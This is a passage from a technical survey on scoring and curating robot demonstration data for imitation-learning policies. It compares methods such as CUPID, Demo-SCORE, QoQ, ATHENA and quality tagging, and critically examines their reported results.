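Suppose a dataset has two successful demonstrations, one that grasps the bowl by its near rim and one by its far rim. In its first rollout, the trained policy grasps the near rim and succeeds. In its second, it grasps the far rim and the bowl slips. The table gives invented totals of the action influences, already divided by *T*.

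| Demonstration | Effect on rollout 1 (success, +1) | Effect on rollout 2 (failure, −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near rim | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1)/2 = 1 |
| Far rim | 2 | 5 | (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5 |

The far-rim demonstration also made the successful rollout more likely, perhaps because both demonstrations lift and carry the bowl in the same way. But it contributed more to the failure, so it ranks last. Removing it should raise *J* by 1.5/2, or 0.75. Since *J* is 0 when half the rollouts succeed and 1 when all of them do, the success rate should rise from 50% to 87.5%. This prediction is crude because the removed demonstration is half the data, but CUPID uses only the order of the scores.

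If failures counted as 0 instead of −1, the scores would be 1.5 and 1, and both demonstrations would look helpful. Agia and colleagues found that CUPID also works with returns of 0 for failures but may then need more rollouts. With that scoring, a policy that always fails would give no information.

Diffusion policies need another approximation, because they build up an action over many denoising steps and have no simple formula for its probability. Agia and colleagues use the squared size of the noise that the network predicts, which earlier research on image generators had found to track the effects of leaving data out more closely than the training loss does. The training loss also worked poorly for policies, as the training pairs with the highest influence rarely resembled the rollout actions they had supposedly caused. Agia and colleagues also compress each gradient to 4,000 numbers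 with a random projection.

### Results on robomimic and a real arm

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on three robomimic tasks, each with 300 demonstrations from operators of mixed skill. They report that less than 33% of the data can be enough for state-of-the-art performance. That result comes from one task, Transport, in which two arms must coordinate precisely, and from CUPID-QUALITY, a version that weights the influence ranking and a general quality score equally. This version beat the original Diffusion Policy using that fraction of the data and less than a tenth of the parameters.

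The other two tasks gave different results. On Square, the nut-and-peg task, removing almost any demonstration lowered the success rate. On Lift, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance, but the policy trained on the uncurated data already succeeded every time.

Human quality labels predicted policy performance poorly. DemInf, the mutual-information method, selected demonstrations with better labels than CUPID did, but policies trained on CUPID's selections performed at least as well. CUPID-QUALITY outperformed selection by the labels themselves in three of five comparisons.

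On a real arm, the researchers designed three tasks with different faults in the data:

- **Figure-8.** The robot ties a rope in a figure-8 pattern. The 160 demonstrations range from steady ones to ones with retries and uneven progress. CUPID improved the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and selecting new ones, and adding the quality score improved it further.
- **TuckBox.** The robot moves a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slides the bin, and in 40 the operator picks it up and repositions it first. During testing, the researchers secretly changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After curation with CUPID, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts.
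- **Bookshelf.** The robot has to pull a book upward if another book lies on top, and horizontally otherwise. Of the 80 demonstrations with a white background, 60 show the horizontal pull, so the policy learned to associate the two. It succeeded in 44% of rollouts, and CUPID raised this to 84%.

The quality score made curation worse on TuckBox and Bookshelf. It penalizes demonstrations with outlying or noisy action influences, on the theory that these indicate poor execution. On TuckBox, picking up the bin involves more varied motion than sliding it, so the score penalized the only strategy that still worked. On Bookshelf, it favored the horizontal pull for the same reason, and the policy hardly improved. DemInf made both mistakes too. A general quality score therefore helps when poor execution limits the policy, but a team may not know in advance whether it does.

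CUPID's ranking of demonstrations settled after only 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square and 50 to 100 on Transport. However, the user still has to decide how many demonstrations to keep, and scoring them takes about as much compute as training the policy.

CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, so it can favor redundant ones. Suppose two near copies each score 4 because they support the same successful grasp, while a third demonstration scores 3 because it supports a different one. A team choosing the top two would take both copies and miss the other grasp. *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing each demonstration's pattern of effects across the rollouts. It favors demonstrations that support success in ways the chosen set doesn't yet cover. On three real-world tasks that combined real and simulated demonstrations, choosing the simulated ones this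 way raised the success rate by 65, 35 and 80 percentage points over using all of them. This selection also beat random ones of the same size.

### Demo-SCORE

Rollouts can guide curation without any gradients. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, present Demo-SCORE, which looks for demonstrations that resemble the policy's failures. It collects rollouts from several *checkpoints*, copies of the policy saved at different points in training. A small neural network then learns to predict from a single state whether the rollout it came from succeeded. The software averages this prediction *q* over all *T* states in a demonstration and keeps the demonstration if

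$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(\text{success}\mid s_t) > \gamma$$

The threshold γ is the network's average prediction over its training rollouts. If about 80% of those rollouts succeeded, γ will be roughly 0.8, and a demonstration must score above the average rollout to be kept. Unlike CUPID, Demo-SCORE therefore doesn't require the user to choose how many demonstrations to remove. On the nut-and-peg task, it discarded between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture.

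The network can easily learn quirks of one checkpoint instead of real differences between strategies. Chen and colleagues therefore train a separate network on the rollouts from each checkpoint except the last, and keep the network that best predicts the outcomes of the last checkpoint's rollouts. Without this step, average success on the nut-and-peg task was 88.5% instead of 94.4%.

The simulated datasets used to test Demo-SCORE mixed different strategies, all of which completed the task. On the nut-and-peg task, training on all the demonstrations gave an average success rate of 79.9%. Adding the policy's own successful rollouts to the training data raised it to 88.2%, while Demo-SCORE reached 94.4%. With only 80 rollouts, ten from each training checkpoint and 50 from the last, Demo-SCORE still reached 92.0%.

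On four tasks with ALOHA, a two-armed robot, success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points. The method discarded demonstrations in which the robot approached a strawberry from above or gripped a pen by the edge of its cap, which people could do successfully but the policy couldn't do reliably. On a longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans, the original policy never succeeded. With the classifier trained on the share of subtasks completed instead, full success rose from 0% to 20%.

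Demo-SCORE can confuse a difficult situation with a bad strategy. If the policy often fails when the bowl is far away, the states in those rollouts will look bad, and the filter may discard the demonstrations with distant bowls that the policy needs most. Agia and colleagues report a similar error on Bookshelf, where Demo-SCORE attributed failures to the stacked book instead of the white background. They couldn't use it on TuckBox because the policy never succeeded, which left the classifier with no positive examples. Their real-robot comparison was somewhat unfair to Demo-SCORE, though, because they gave it 25 rollouts from a single checkpoint, which rules out the validation across checkpoints that the Demo-SCORE paper found important.

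### QoQ

Rollouts on a real robot take time and supervision. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, March 2026) introduced QoQ, a method that can work without rollouts if the team has a few trusted demonstrations that weren't used for training. QoQ estimates how much each training pair reduces the policy's loss on these held-out demonstrations.

QoQ leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly. Let *g*(s, a) be the gradient of log π_θ(a|s), scaled to length one. The score of a training pair is its best match with any pair in the held-out set *V*:

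$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a')\in V}\; g(s',a')^{\top} g(s,a)$$

A value near 1 means that learning from the training pair would move the parameters in almost the same direction as learning from the held-out pair. A demonstration's score is the average of these values over its pairs.

Lee and colleagues use the best match rather than the average because most held-out pairs are irrelevant to any given training pair. For example, a training grasp might score −0.1 against a held-out reach, 0.8 against a grasp, 0 against a lift and 0.1 against a placement. The average is 0.2, even though the policy needs to learn that grasp. In an experiment on grasping a banana, averaging led to worse selections and less successful policies. Selecting individual pairs instead of whole demonstrations had the same effect. In early tests, it had kept many near-identical grasps and discarded the reaches.

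The first two experiments in the table mixed successful and failed demonstrations. The last used only successful demonstrations with a peach, a mango, a snack and gum to teach the robot to move a banana. "Best alternative" refers to two methods that select data by its similarity to the held-out demonstrations.

| Task | Training demonstrations | Held out | Success with QoQ | Success with best alternative |
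|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, simulated | 100 successful, 100 failed | 10 | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Grasp a banana, real robot | 60 successful, 40 failed | 10 | 86.7% | 56.7% |
| Move a banana, real robot | 80 with other objects | 10 | 93.3% | Below 93.3% |

The first two results are less impressive than they look because Lee and colleagues kept exactly as many demonstrations as there were successes. A team would know that number only after checking every outcome, and could then remove all the failures without influence scores. The last experiment is more informative because a success check couldn't have chosen between the objects.

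QoQ might have trouble with demonstration E, in which the gripper opens too soon. Its reach, grasp and lift would match the held-out demonstrations, and averaging could hide the few wrong steps. The early release might also match a correct release over the plate. In the can experiment, Lee and colleagues removed the reaching motion from the held-out set because successes and failures shared it. A team can do this only if it already knows roughly where the faults occur.

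The method also assumes that a lower loss on held-out demonstrations leads to more successful rollouts, which Agia and colleagues doubt. Lee and colleagues offer a version that uses rollouts as the held-out set and subtracts each demonstration's match with the failed rollouts from its score. On a cabinet-opening task, they scored 150 demonstrations using 5 successful and 15 failed rollouts. Training on the 100 highest-scoring demonstrations gave a higher success rate than training on all 150.

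*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (November 2026) describes a method that avoids even the initial training. The method runs the candidate and target demonstrations through an already pretrained policy and scores the candidates from the results, without computing gradients.

### ATHENA

Agia and colleagues used CUPID to compute influence scores for small policies that each learned one task. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATHENA*, extend the approach to π0, a 3.3-billion-parameter policy fine-tuned on 50 simulated two-armed tasks at once. The dataset has 2,500 demonstrations and about 560,500 steps. ATHENA scores it in 26 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with the 8,055 they estimate CUPID would need.

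Most of the saving comes from the structure of a neural network's layers. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, one step's gradient has a million entries, but each entry is the product of one input and one output error. ATHENA compresses the list of 1,000 inputs and the list of 1,000 output errors without ever building the full gradient. It also replaces the Hessian with an approximation that keeps only the most important directions.

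A single ranking across many tasks causes another problem, because influence scores from different tasks aren't on the same scale. In one such ranking of 720 real demonstrations, the top two-thirds included 115 of the 120 fruit-picking demonstrations but only 13 of the 120 bowl-stacking ones. ATHENA instead ranks each demonstration once by its effect on its own task and once by its effect on all the other tasks. It converts each rank to a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies the two. A demonstration that ranks 10th of 50 on its own task gets 0.8 for that rank. If it ranks in the middle on the other tasks, it gets 0.5 for that, and the product is 0.4.

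The next table gives average success rates on the 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues used π0 to score the demonstrations and then trained both π0 and a newer model, π0.5, on the same selected demonstrations. The randomized scenes are harder.

| Demonstrations removed | π0, standard scenes | π0, randomized scenes | π0.5, standard scenes | π0.5, randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 15.4% | 57.0% | 25.7% |
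| 10% | 44.7% | 17.7% | 67.3% | 37.8% |
| 25% | 42.0% | 14.8% | 64.2% | 37.2% |
| 50% | 43.4% | 17.3% | 63.3% | 34.2% |
| 75% | 35.4% | 12.4% | 53.9% | 26.7% |
| 90% | 23.9% | 9.7% | 37.9% | 16.8% |

For π0, removing half the data did not hurt performance, but the gains were small, and removing 25% gave worse results than removing 50%. This suggests that some of the differences are due to chance.

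The gains for π0.5 are much larger, which is odd because the scores came from the other model. A poor baseline may be part of the explanation. The π0.5 model trained on all the data clicked a bell in only 6% of standard scenes but in 85% of the harder ones. Removing 10% of the data led to a gain of 10.3 percentage points in standard scenes, and 6.4 of those points came from four tasks: clicking a bell, clicking an alarm clock, hammering a block and opening a laptop.

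On six real tasks with 25 trials each, training on all 720 demonstrations gave an average success rate of 60.0%. Keeping the two-thirds that ATHENA ranked highest raised this to 68.0%, while a random two-thirds gave 50.0% and the shortest two-thirds gave 47.3%. Selecting the shortest demonstrations was no better than selecting at random, although duration explained much of the success of simpler metrics on other datasets. Xu and colleagues describe all 720 demonstrations as high quality, so the longer ones may have contained fewer mistakes than the longer ones in robomimic.

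### What a score depends on

The choice between these methods depends largely on what a team can provide.

| Method | Rollouts | Trusted demonstrations | Checkpoints | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | 25–100 per task, which may all be failures | None | One | The local approximation ranks demonstrations correctly |
| Demo-SCORE | 80–400, with both successes and failures | None | Several | Good and bad strategies pass through different states |
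| QoQ | None in the standard version | 10–20 | One | Lower loss on held-out demonstrations means more success |
| ATHENA | Some for every task | None | One | The same as CUPID, with further approximations |

Each score also applies only to a particular policy, task and test condition. In the bowl example, suppose a cup blocks the near rim. The policy takes the same actions as before, but the near-rim rollout fails and the far-rim rollout succeeds. The action influences stay the same and the outcomes change sign, so the near-rim demonstration's score falls from 1 to −1 and the far-rim demonstration's rises from −1.5 to 1.5. In TuckBox, a real example, sliding would probably have succeeded with the bin's original weight distribution, and CUPID would have had no reason to discard the sliding demonstrations. Demonstration D gets credit for its recovery only if the policy sometimes misses the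 bowl and recovers the same way.

Some faults in demonstrations do harm more than one policy. Agia and colleagues used small diffusion policies to select demonstrations for Figure-8 and TuckBox, and π0 also improved when they fine-tuned it on those selections. A small policy could therefore score demonstrations for a large one with much less compute. But π0 did no better than the diffusion policies on the selected data, and sometimes slightly worse, though it had outperformed them before curation. The selections seem to have suited the diffusion policies that produced the scores better than they suited π0.

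Scores also go out of date once a team uses them to curate the data and retrains the policy, because the retrained policy will make different mistakes. A second round of curation therefore needs new scores and, for CUPID, Demo-SCORE and ATHENA, new rollouts.

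## Whether acting on the scores improves the policy

The developers of most of these methods report that discarding low-scoring demonstrations improved a policy, but each team chose its own datasets and compared its method with only a few others. In two audits from June 2026, Bedi ran the same tests on seven metrics. Bedi created the faults and so knew exactly which demonstrations were faulty. Each audit measured how well the metrics separated faulty demonstrations from clean ones, and how often a policy succeeded after training on the demonstrations each metric ranked highest.

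### Perturbations and early release

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* used Bedi's small pick-and-place simulation, with 40% of the demonstrations faulty in every dataset. One version had four kinds of perturbation: noise like a shaky operator's, a fast tremor, a recording that stops about halfway, and a detour where the arm retraces part of its path. In the other version, the gripper opened while carrying the object, as in demonstration E. Every policy trained on exactly 150 demonstrations, so the amount of data could not affect how the metrics compared.

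| Metric | Perturbations, AUROC | Perturbations, success | Early release, AUROC | Early release, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.97 | 71% | 0.54 | 35% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | 48% |
| Length | 0.63 | 57% | 0.50 | 39% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.53 | – | 0.76 | 37% |
| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70% | 0.24 | 27% |
| Combined action statistics | 0.00 | 56% | 0.29 | 32% |
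| Spread of the actions | 0.00 | 41% | 0.47 | 31% |
| No curation | – | 55% | – | 36% |
| Clean demonstrations only | – | 72% | – | 63% |

The isolation forest, which looks for unusual commands, detected the perturbations almost perfectly, and a policy trained on the demonstrations it selected came within a point of one trained only on clean demonstrations. It detected early release little better than chance. The nearest-neighbor metric, which also compares states, detected early release with an AUROC of 0.86, but success rose only from 36% to 48%. Bedi describes this as recovering a third of the lost success, although 12 of the 27 lost points is 44%.

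Even a good detector misses some faulty demonstrations. Suppose 40% of the demonstrations in a dataset are faulty, and the scores of clean and faulty demonstrations follow two bell curves of equal width. Keeping the top 60% of the dataset, as ranked by a metric with an AUROC of 0.86, then reduces the faulty share to about 18%. Tremor at that level mostly averages out, but each remaining early release still gives the policy an example of the gripper opening at the wrong moment.

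The success rates are rough because each one averages only three training runs. For perturbations, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 20 points. The combined metric ranked nearly every faulty demonstration above the clean ones, but the policy trained with it did only as well as one trained without curation. Curating by smoothness produced a policy that succeeded 70% of the time, even though smoothness was no better than chance at finding perturbations.

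Across the seven metrics, those that better detected early release generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between detection and policy success. These results support a weaker claim than Bedi's conclusion that a metric's detection score is a poor guide to its value for curation. Nearest neighbors detected the fault better than trajectory alignment, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.76, and produced a policy that scored 11 points higher. Bedi treats the two as about equally good detectors and uses the gap between their policies as the main example for its conclusion.

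### How recording length inflated the scores

Bedi's *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* provides the stronger evidence against relying on detection. It uses a LIBERO task of putting a bowl on a plate, with 16 clean demonstrations and 64 in which the gripper opens during the lift. Bedi used each metric to select 60 of the 80 demonstrations, then averaged the resulting success rate over three training runs with 30 rollouts each.

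The faulty recordings were longer than the clean ones because the arm carried on without the bowl until the 500-step limit. The table gives each metric's AUROC on the full recordings and after Bedi cut them all to 324 steps. By that point, the gripper had opened in 91% of the faulty recordings.

| Metric | AUROC, full recordings | AUROC, equal length | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper timing | 0.957 | 0.804 | 13% |
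| Smoothness and gripper timing combined | 1.000 | 0.761 | 91% |
| Nearest neighbors | 1.000 | 0.712 | 59% |
| Trajectory alignment | 1.000 | 0.638 | 90% |
| Path length | 1.000 | 0.500 | – |
| Smoothness | 0.979 | 0.447 | 63% |
| Isolation forest | 1.000 | 0.440 | 3% |
| Low spread of the actions | 0.000 | 0.280 | 78% |
| No curation | – | – | 3% |
| Clean demonstrations only | – | – | 93% |

Five metrics had looked perfect when the recordings differed in length. With equal lengths, one of them, the isolation forest, scored slightly below chance, so its perfect score had come entirely from length. Length can be a useful clue when failed attempts run longer, but a team can then sort by length and skip the more complicated metric. Length doesn't help if operators stop recording as soon as they drop something.

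Gripper timing, which records when the gripper first reopens, was the best detector after this correction. The policy it produced succeeded in 13% of rollouts, while the policy produced by trajectory alignment, a much weaker detector, succeeded in 90%. Bedi recommends judging a curation method by the policy it produces. This is good advice, but the experiment supports it less strongly than the table suggests.

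### A selection that is still mostly faulty

Only 16 of these 80 demonstrations are clean, so any subset of 60 includes at least 44 faulty ones. Selecting 60 with a perfect metric would reduce the share of faulty demonstrations only from 80% to 73%. That small a reduction can't by itself explain a rise in success from 3% to about 90%.

The share of faults doesn't explain the gap between gripper timing and trajectory alignment either. Each clean demonstration that a metric discards ranks below at least 44 faulty ones it keeps, which lowers its AUROC. Unless many scores were tied, gripper timing's AUROC of 0.804 means it discarded at most four clean demonstrations, so at most 48 of the 60 it kept (80%) were faulty. At least 73% of trajectory alignment's selection was faulty, yet the resulting policy succeeded nearly seven times as often.

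Bedi's explanation is that selecting by gripper timing kept faulty demonstrations in which the gripper opened relatively late and discarded some clean ones. Which demonstrations remain may well matter more than how many are faulty, but Bedi doesn't report how many clean ones each metric kept. Bedi also doesn't compare the results with those from 60 demonstrations chosen at random.

Chance in training is another likely cause. A policy on this task tends to drop the bowl either almost every time or almost never. The nearest-neighbor average success rate of 59%, with a standard deviation of 42 points, implies two runs near 90% and one with no successes. The policy from the combined metric, which weights smoothness and gripper timing equally, reached 91%, although those metrics separately led to 63% and 13%.

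A follow-up shows how unstable the results are. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, Bedi (2026) repeated the experiment on three LIBERO tasks, with the same proportion of faults and five training runs per condition. Bedi also tested whether scoring each stage of a demonstration separately helps.

| Selection method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curation | 11% | 64% | 13% |
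| One metric for the whole recording | 92% | 58% | 31% |
| The same metric in every stage | 91% | 83% | 48% |
| A different metric for each stage | 86% | 78% | 23% |
| Clean demonstrations only | 93% | 91% | 97% |

On Task 2, policies trained without curation averaged a 64% success rate, even though 80% of their demonstrations were faulty. Policies trained on demonstrations selected by a single whole-recording metric did slightly worse on average, with success rates of 90%, 3%, 0%, 97% and 100% in the five runs. With only three runs, the average could easily have been very different.

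Curation clearly helped on Task 1, where all five runs with the whole-recording metric had success rates between 90% and 93%. One possible explanation is that the policy's gripper command is roughly an average of the recorded ones, so removing a few more wrong openings could be enough to switch it from "open" to "closed". Testing this would require removing the faulty demonstrations a few at a time and training several policies at each step.

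Using a different metric for each stage was never the best method. Bedi's explanation is that only the lift stage contains the fault, so averaging the rankings from four stages gives the useful ranking a quarter of the weight. That is plausible, but the results on Tasks 2 and 3 vary too much between runs to rank the three curation methods reliably.

Two features of the LIBERO audit limit its practical value. The isolation forest, nearest neighbors and trajectory alignment all used clean demonstrations as a reference, and a team that has such demonstrations could train on them instead. In this experiment, training on 16 clean demonstrations gave 93% success, slightly more than trajectory alignment achieved. The dataset also had far more faults than the 20% to 40% Bedi considers typical.

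Gripper timing is also an exception to the earlier audit's conclusion that metrics using only actions miss structural errors. It uses only the opening and closing of the gripper, yet it was the best detector of an early release. General statistics such as smoothness missed the fault because they don't measure when the gripper opens. However, Bedi designed gripper timing for this fault, and it would be little help in detecting a bowl placed beside the plate.

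### AXIS-Bench

Artificial faults make it easy to know which demonstrations are bad, but real operators make less obvious mistakes. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS-Bench, which uses 5,000 demonstrations that people recorded in simulation. The researchers pretrained three vision-language-action models on them, fine-tuned each model on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks, and ran 1,200 rollouts per policy.

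The simulator records where every object is, so software can measure progress directly. One score, called object-centric, combines the object's progress toward the goal, *p*, with the distance *d* between gripper and object:

$$r_t = 0.8\,p_t + 0.2\,\big(1-\tanh(5d_t)\big)$$

When distances are measured in meters, moving the gripper to the object from 20 centimeters away raises this score by only about 0.15. The other score, called approach-aware, gives up to 0.5 for the approach and the rest for contact and what happens to the object afterwards, so it distinguishes more clearly between an operator reaching for the bowl and one who is hesitating.

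For each step, the software calculates Δ, the change in the score over a window of ten frames. A whole demonstration's quality is the share of its steps with a positive Δ. Yan and colleagues then used these numbers in three ways:

- **Discarding** kept the best half of the data, either as individual steps or as whole demonstrations.
- **Weighting** kept everything but multiplied each step's loss by the smaller of e^(10Δ) and 2. A step without progress has a weight of 1, and one that loses 0.1 has a weight of 0.37.
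- **Tagging** kept everything at equal weight but added a quality tag from 1 to 5 to the written instruction. During fine-tuning and testing, the tag was always 5.

The paper's main result is that tagging whole demonstrations with the approach-aware score improved all three models. It reports relative gains of 1%, 74% and 8%, which are much smaller in percentage points.

| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA |
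|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the 5,000 demonstrations | 8.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| Success with ordinary behavior cloning | 57.4% | 5.1% | 25.8% |
| Success with quality tags | 58.0% | 8.8% | 27.8% |
| Gain from tags, in points | 0.6 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Effect of a constant tag after ordinary pretraining, in points | −0.3 | +0.8 | +1.8 |

For the last row, the researchers pretrained without tags, then added the same tag to every fine-tuning demonstration and every test instruction. This tag carries no information about quality, yet X-VLA gained 1.8 points. Most of X-VLA's improvement may therefore not come from telling good demonstrations from poor ones.

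The gains also varied between training runs. Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison with three runs per model. Tags improved results in six of the nine pairs of runs, worsened them in two, and made no difference in one. SmolVLA's average relative gain fell from 74% to 23%, with a standard deviation of 45%. The average effect remained positive for every model, but a team that trains only once may not see a gain.

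No treatment was best for all three models. SmolVLA generally did best with tagging, whereas X-VLA did better with discarding than with tagging in all four comparisons. For π0.5, tagging and weighting gave similar averages, both higher than the average for discarding. Tagging usually worked better when applied to whole demonstrations, and discarding when applied to individual steps, although for π0.5 both patterns were reversed on average in the repeated runs.

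The scores contained useful information. Yan and colleagues compared the highest-scoring half of the data with a random half for two of the models. With the approach-aware score, choosing whole demonstrations beat random selection by 1.1 points for SmolVLA and 5.8 for X-VLA, while choosing individual steps beat it by 3.1 and 2.6. The object-centric score was less dependable. Choosing steps with it did 3.2 points better than random selection for SmolVLA but 3.0 points worse for X-VLA.

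Agreement with human judgments was a poor guide to which score to use. Three annotators marked unproductive intervals in 50 demonstrations. The approach-aware score agreed less with their judgments than the object-centric score did (rank correlations of 0.526 and 0.612), yet its tags helped all three models. The difference in correlation is small for 50 demonstrations, but Agia and colleagues also found that human quality labels predicted policy performance poorly.

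On a real robot arm, pretraining on simulated demonstrations raised success far more than labeling their quality did. Pretraining π0.5 on 19,250 simulated demonstrations before fine-tuning raised average success on ten tasks from 9.6% to 31.7%. Adding quality tags raised it to 32.5%, or two more successes in 240 trials.

### Lessons from the REAL-I competition

In the 2026 REAL-I competition, teams trained policies for a two-armed humanoid robot and could use only the organizers' demonstrations. For the final, they had a large dataset from an earlier round and about 100 new demonstrations of each task from the competition site. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how three teams used this data.

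The winning team, NUS-CLEAR, removed the shortest 5% and the longest 5% of the new demonstrations. The short ones were often incomplete, and the long ones often contained hesitation or repeated attempts. The team then used the removed demonstrations to choose when to stop training. At each checkpoint, it measured the policy's error in predicting the actions in those demonstrations, since a rising error would suggest that the policy was losing skills from the earlier round.

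RCL-Lab came a close second without any filtering, scoring 69.1 points out of 100, while the winner, NUS-CLEAR, scored 71.0. The teams also used different pretrained models and training schedules, so the 1.9-point difference doesn't show how much NUS-CLEAR's filter contributed.

A third team, Deeptouch.ai, used length for the opposite purpose. In the parcel-scanning task, the robot had to turn over any parcel whose label faced down, which made those demonstrations longer. To find them, the team selected recordings longer than the median, looked for an additional opening and closing of the gripper, and checked the results by hand. It then doubled their share in training. A filter for unusually long demonstrations might have removed some of the examples the policy needed most.

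Wang and colleagues acknowledge that NUS-CLEAR's filter also removed useful recoveries. They accepted this because the long demonstrations contained many bad actions and only a few corrections. With about 100 demonstrations, the policy could learn the mistakes without seeing enough examples of how to fix them. They found that discarding the long demonstrations worked better, but the paper gives no success rates for the comparison. They recommend labeling short segments as progress, failure or recovery, which they didn't have time to do.

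### Quality tags in π0.7

Physical Intelligence has tried something close to this on a much larger scale. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language-action model trained on good demonstrations, poor demonstrations, failures, and rollouts from the company's earlier models. The training prompts include three kinds of tags:

- **Speed** is the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 steps.
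- **Quality** is a score from 1 to 5 for the whole recording.
- **Mistake** says whether the robot made a mistake in the current segment, such as missing a grasp.

Software can calculate the speed tag, but people have to supply the quality and mistake tags. Training leaves out all the tags 15% of the time and sometimes leaves out individual ones, so the model also works without them. When the robot runs, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recordings reach.

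The policy is still trained by behavior cloning, but it becomes π_θ(a|s, q), where *q* stands for the tags, so it can learn different actions for the same state. In Bedi's LIBERO data, the gripper opens during the lift in 64 demonstrations and stays closed in 16, and a policy without tags is trained on both. With correct mistake tags, the gripper would be closed in every part of the lift marked as mistake-free. Conditioning on "no mistakes" should then make the policy hold on to the bowl, even if the gripper drops it in most demonstrations.

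Ai and colleagues tested the tags by training eight new models to fold T-shirts and shorts. Each model trained on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations, or on all of them, with or without tags. Adding lower-quality demonstrations could make a model trained without tags worse, but performance with tags kept improving as the dataset grew. This is the most direct evidence that a team can benefit from demonstrations it would otherwise discard.

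The result covers one kind of task and compares single models, so chance in training could explain part of it. In another comparison, removing the tags from the full model reduced performance on every task, most noticeably in successes per hour. Some of that drop probably comes from losing the speed tag, which is meant to make the robot faster but may not make it more reliable.

Two differences could explain why tags seem to have helped more here than in AXIS-Bench. The π0.7 dataset includes outright failures, so the tags have more bad behavior to separate from the good. People also labeled its mistakes by segment, whereas Yan and colleagues estimated quality from measured progress.

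### Discarding, weighting, tagging or cutting

Demonstration D, in which the operator misses the bowl and then grasps it, shows what each treatment preserves.

| Treatment | Effect on the miss | Effect on the recovery | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep D unchanged | Policy copies it | Policy copies it | Nothing |
| Discard D | Removes it | Removes it | A score for each demonstration |
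| Give all of D less weight | Weakens it | Weakens it | A score for each demonstration |
| Give all of D a low quality tag | Links it to low quality | Links it to low quality | A score and a policy that accepts tags |
| Tag only the miss as a mistake | Links it to mistakes | Keeps it as good behavior | Labels for each segment |
| Cut out the miss | Removes it | Keeps it | The start and end of the miss |

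Discarding is the simplest option and works with any policy. It makes most sense when a recording has little worth saving, such as one with corrupted images, or when the dataset has many similar demonstrations. In a small dataset, the loss of data can outweigh the gain in quality. Lee and colleagues note that a policy trained on a good selection may still do worse than one trained on all the data, because it learns from fewer examples. Demonstration F's motion is correct, so it needs a different treatment. Holk and colleagues found that relabeling such recordings worked better than discarding them.

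Weighting avoids a sharp cutoff between kept and removed data, but a moderate weight may be too weak to fix a serious problem. In the earlier example of demonstration C, the gripper hovers over the bowl in 60 steps and closes in two, all from the same view. Suppose the closing steps get a weight of 2, the maximum in AXIS-Bench, and the idle steps keep a weight of 1. The policy that best fits the weighted data still assigns a probability of 60/64, or 94%, to staying still, so removing most of the idle steps works better here.

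Giving the whole of D a low tag could also make the policy worse at recovering from mistakes. If the robot always runs with a request for quality 5, and most recoveries appear in demonstrations with quality 2 or 3, the policy has seen few recoveries with the requested score. It may not generalize from the others. The mistake tag avoids this problem because it applies only to the miss, although in π0.7 the recovery would still carry D's overall quality score.

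Scores for individual steps have a similar advantage. Under AXIS-Bench's approach-aware score, raising the empty gripper away from the bowl counts as negative progress, and bringing it back counts as positive. Filtering steps by this score would therefore tend to remove the movement away and keep the return. However, Yan and colleagues warn that their labels may undervalue necessary preparation and recovery that produce little immediate progress. An operator who pauses to turn the gripper before the second grasp might get no credit for it.

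Labeling every segment by hand takes a lot of labor, so several groups have tried to automate the tags. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) estimates the quality of actions from past experience and adds the result to the instruction as text. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) trains a network to predict how well each short sequence of actions will turn out, using only the final outcomes of earlier attempts. It then assigns tags by percentile, with a separate tag for uncertain cases. *ALIGN* (2026) predicts the tag directly instead of calculating a continuous score first. If an automatic tag wrongly marks a mistake as good, the policy learns to associate that mistake with good performance.

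Cutting out the faulty part of a demonstration suits faults with a clear start and end. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that researchers often discard failed demonstrations even though parts of them are reusable. In demonstration E, for example, the reach and the grasp are correct, so a team could keep everything until just before the gripper opens. *Facet-0* (2026) describes a robot model whose developers remove segments with teleoperation faults, overloaded sensors or a blocked view of the object, and keep the rest.

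Many policies predict a sequence of actions from each observation, so a training example that starts before the cut can also extend past it. π0.7, for example, predicts 50 actions. If the miss in D begins at step 100, the training example at step 80 still contains 30 actions from the miss. Deleting the miss and joining the two ends would be worse, because the example would then jump from the approach straight into the recovery. The team has to shorten the sequences that reach the cut or leave the actions past it out of the loss.

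## What inspection cannot establish about the learned policy

A team that has removed every fault from its demonstrations still doesn't know what the trained policy will do. The policy will encounter states that no demonstration contains, and it may have learned to rely on cues the expert didn't use.

### States outside the demonstrations

Suppose a team trains only on copies of demonstration A, in which the operator puts the bowl on the plate without a fault. The table describes two invented policies that fit these recordings equally well.

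| Situation | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Any state in A | Same action as A | Same action as A |
| The bowl slips out while the arm carries it | Goes back and grasps it again | Continues to the plate empty |

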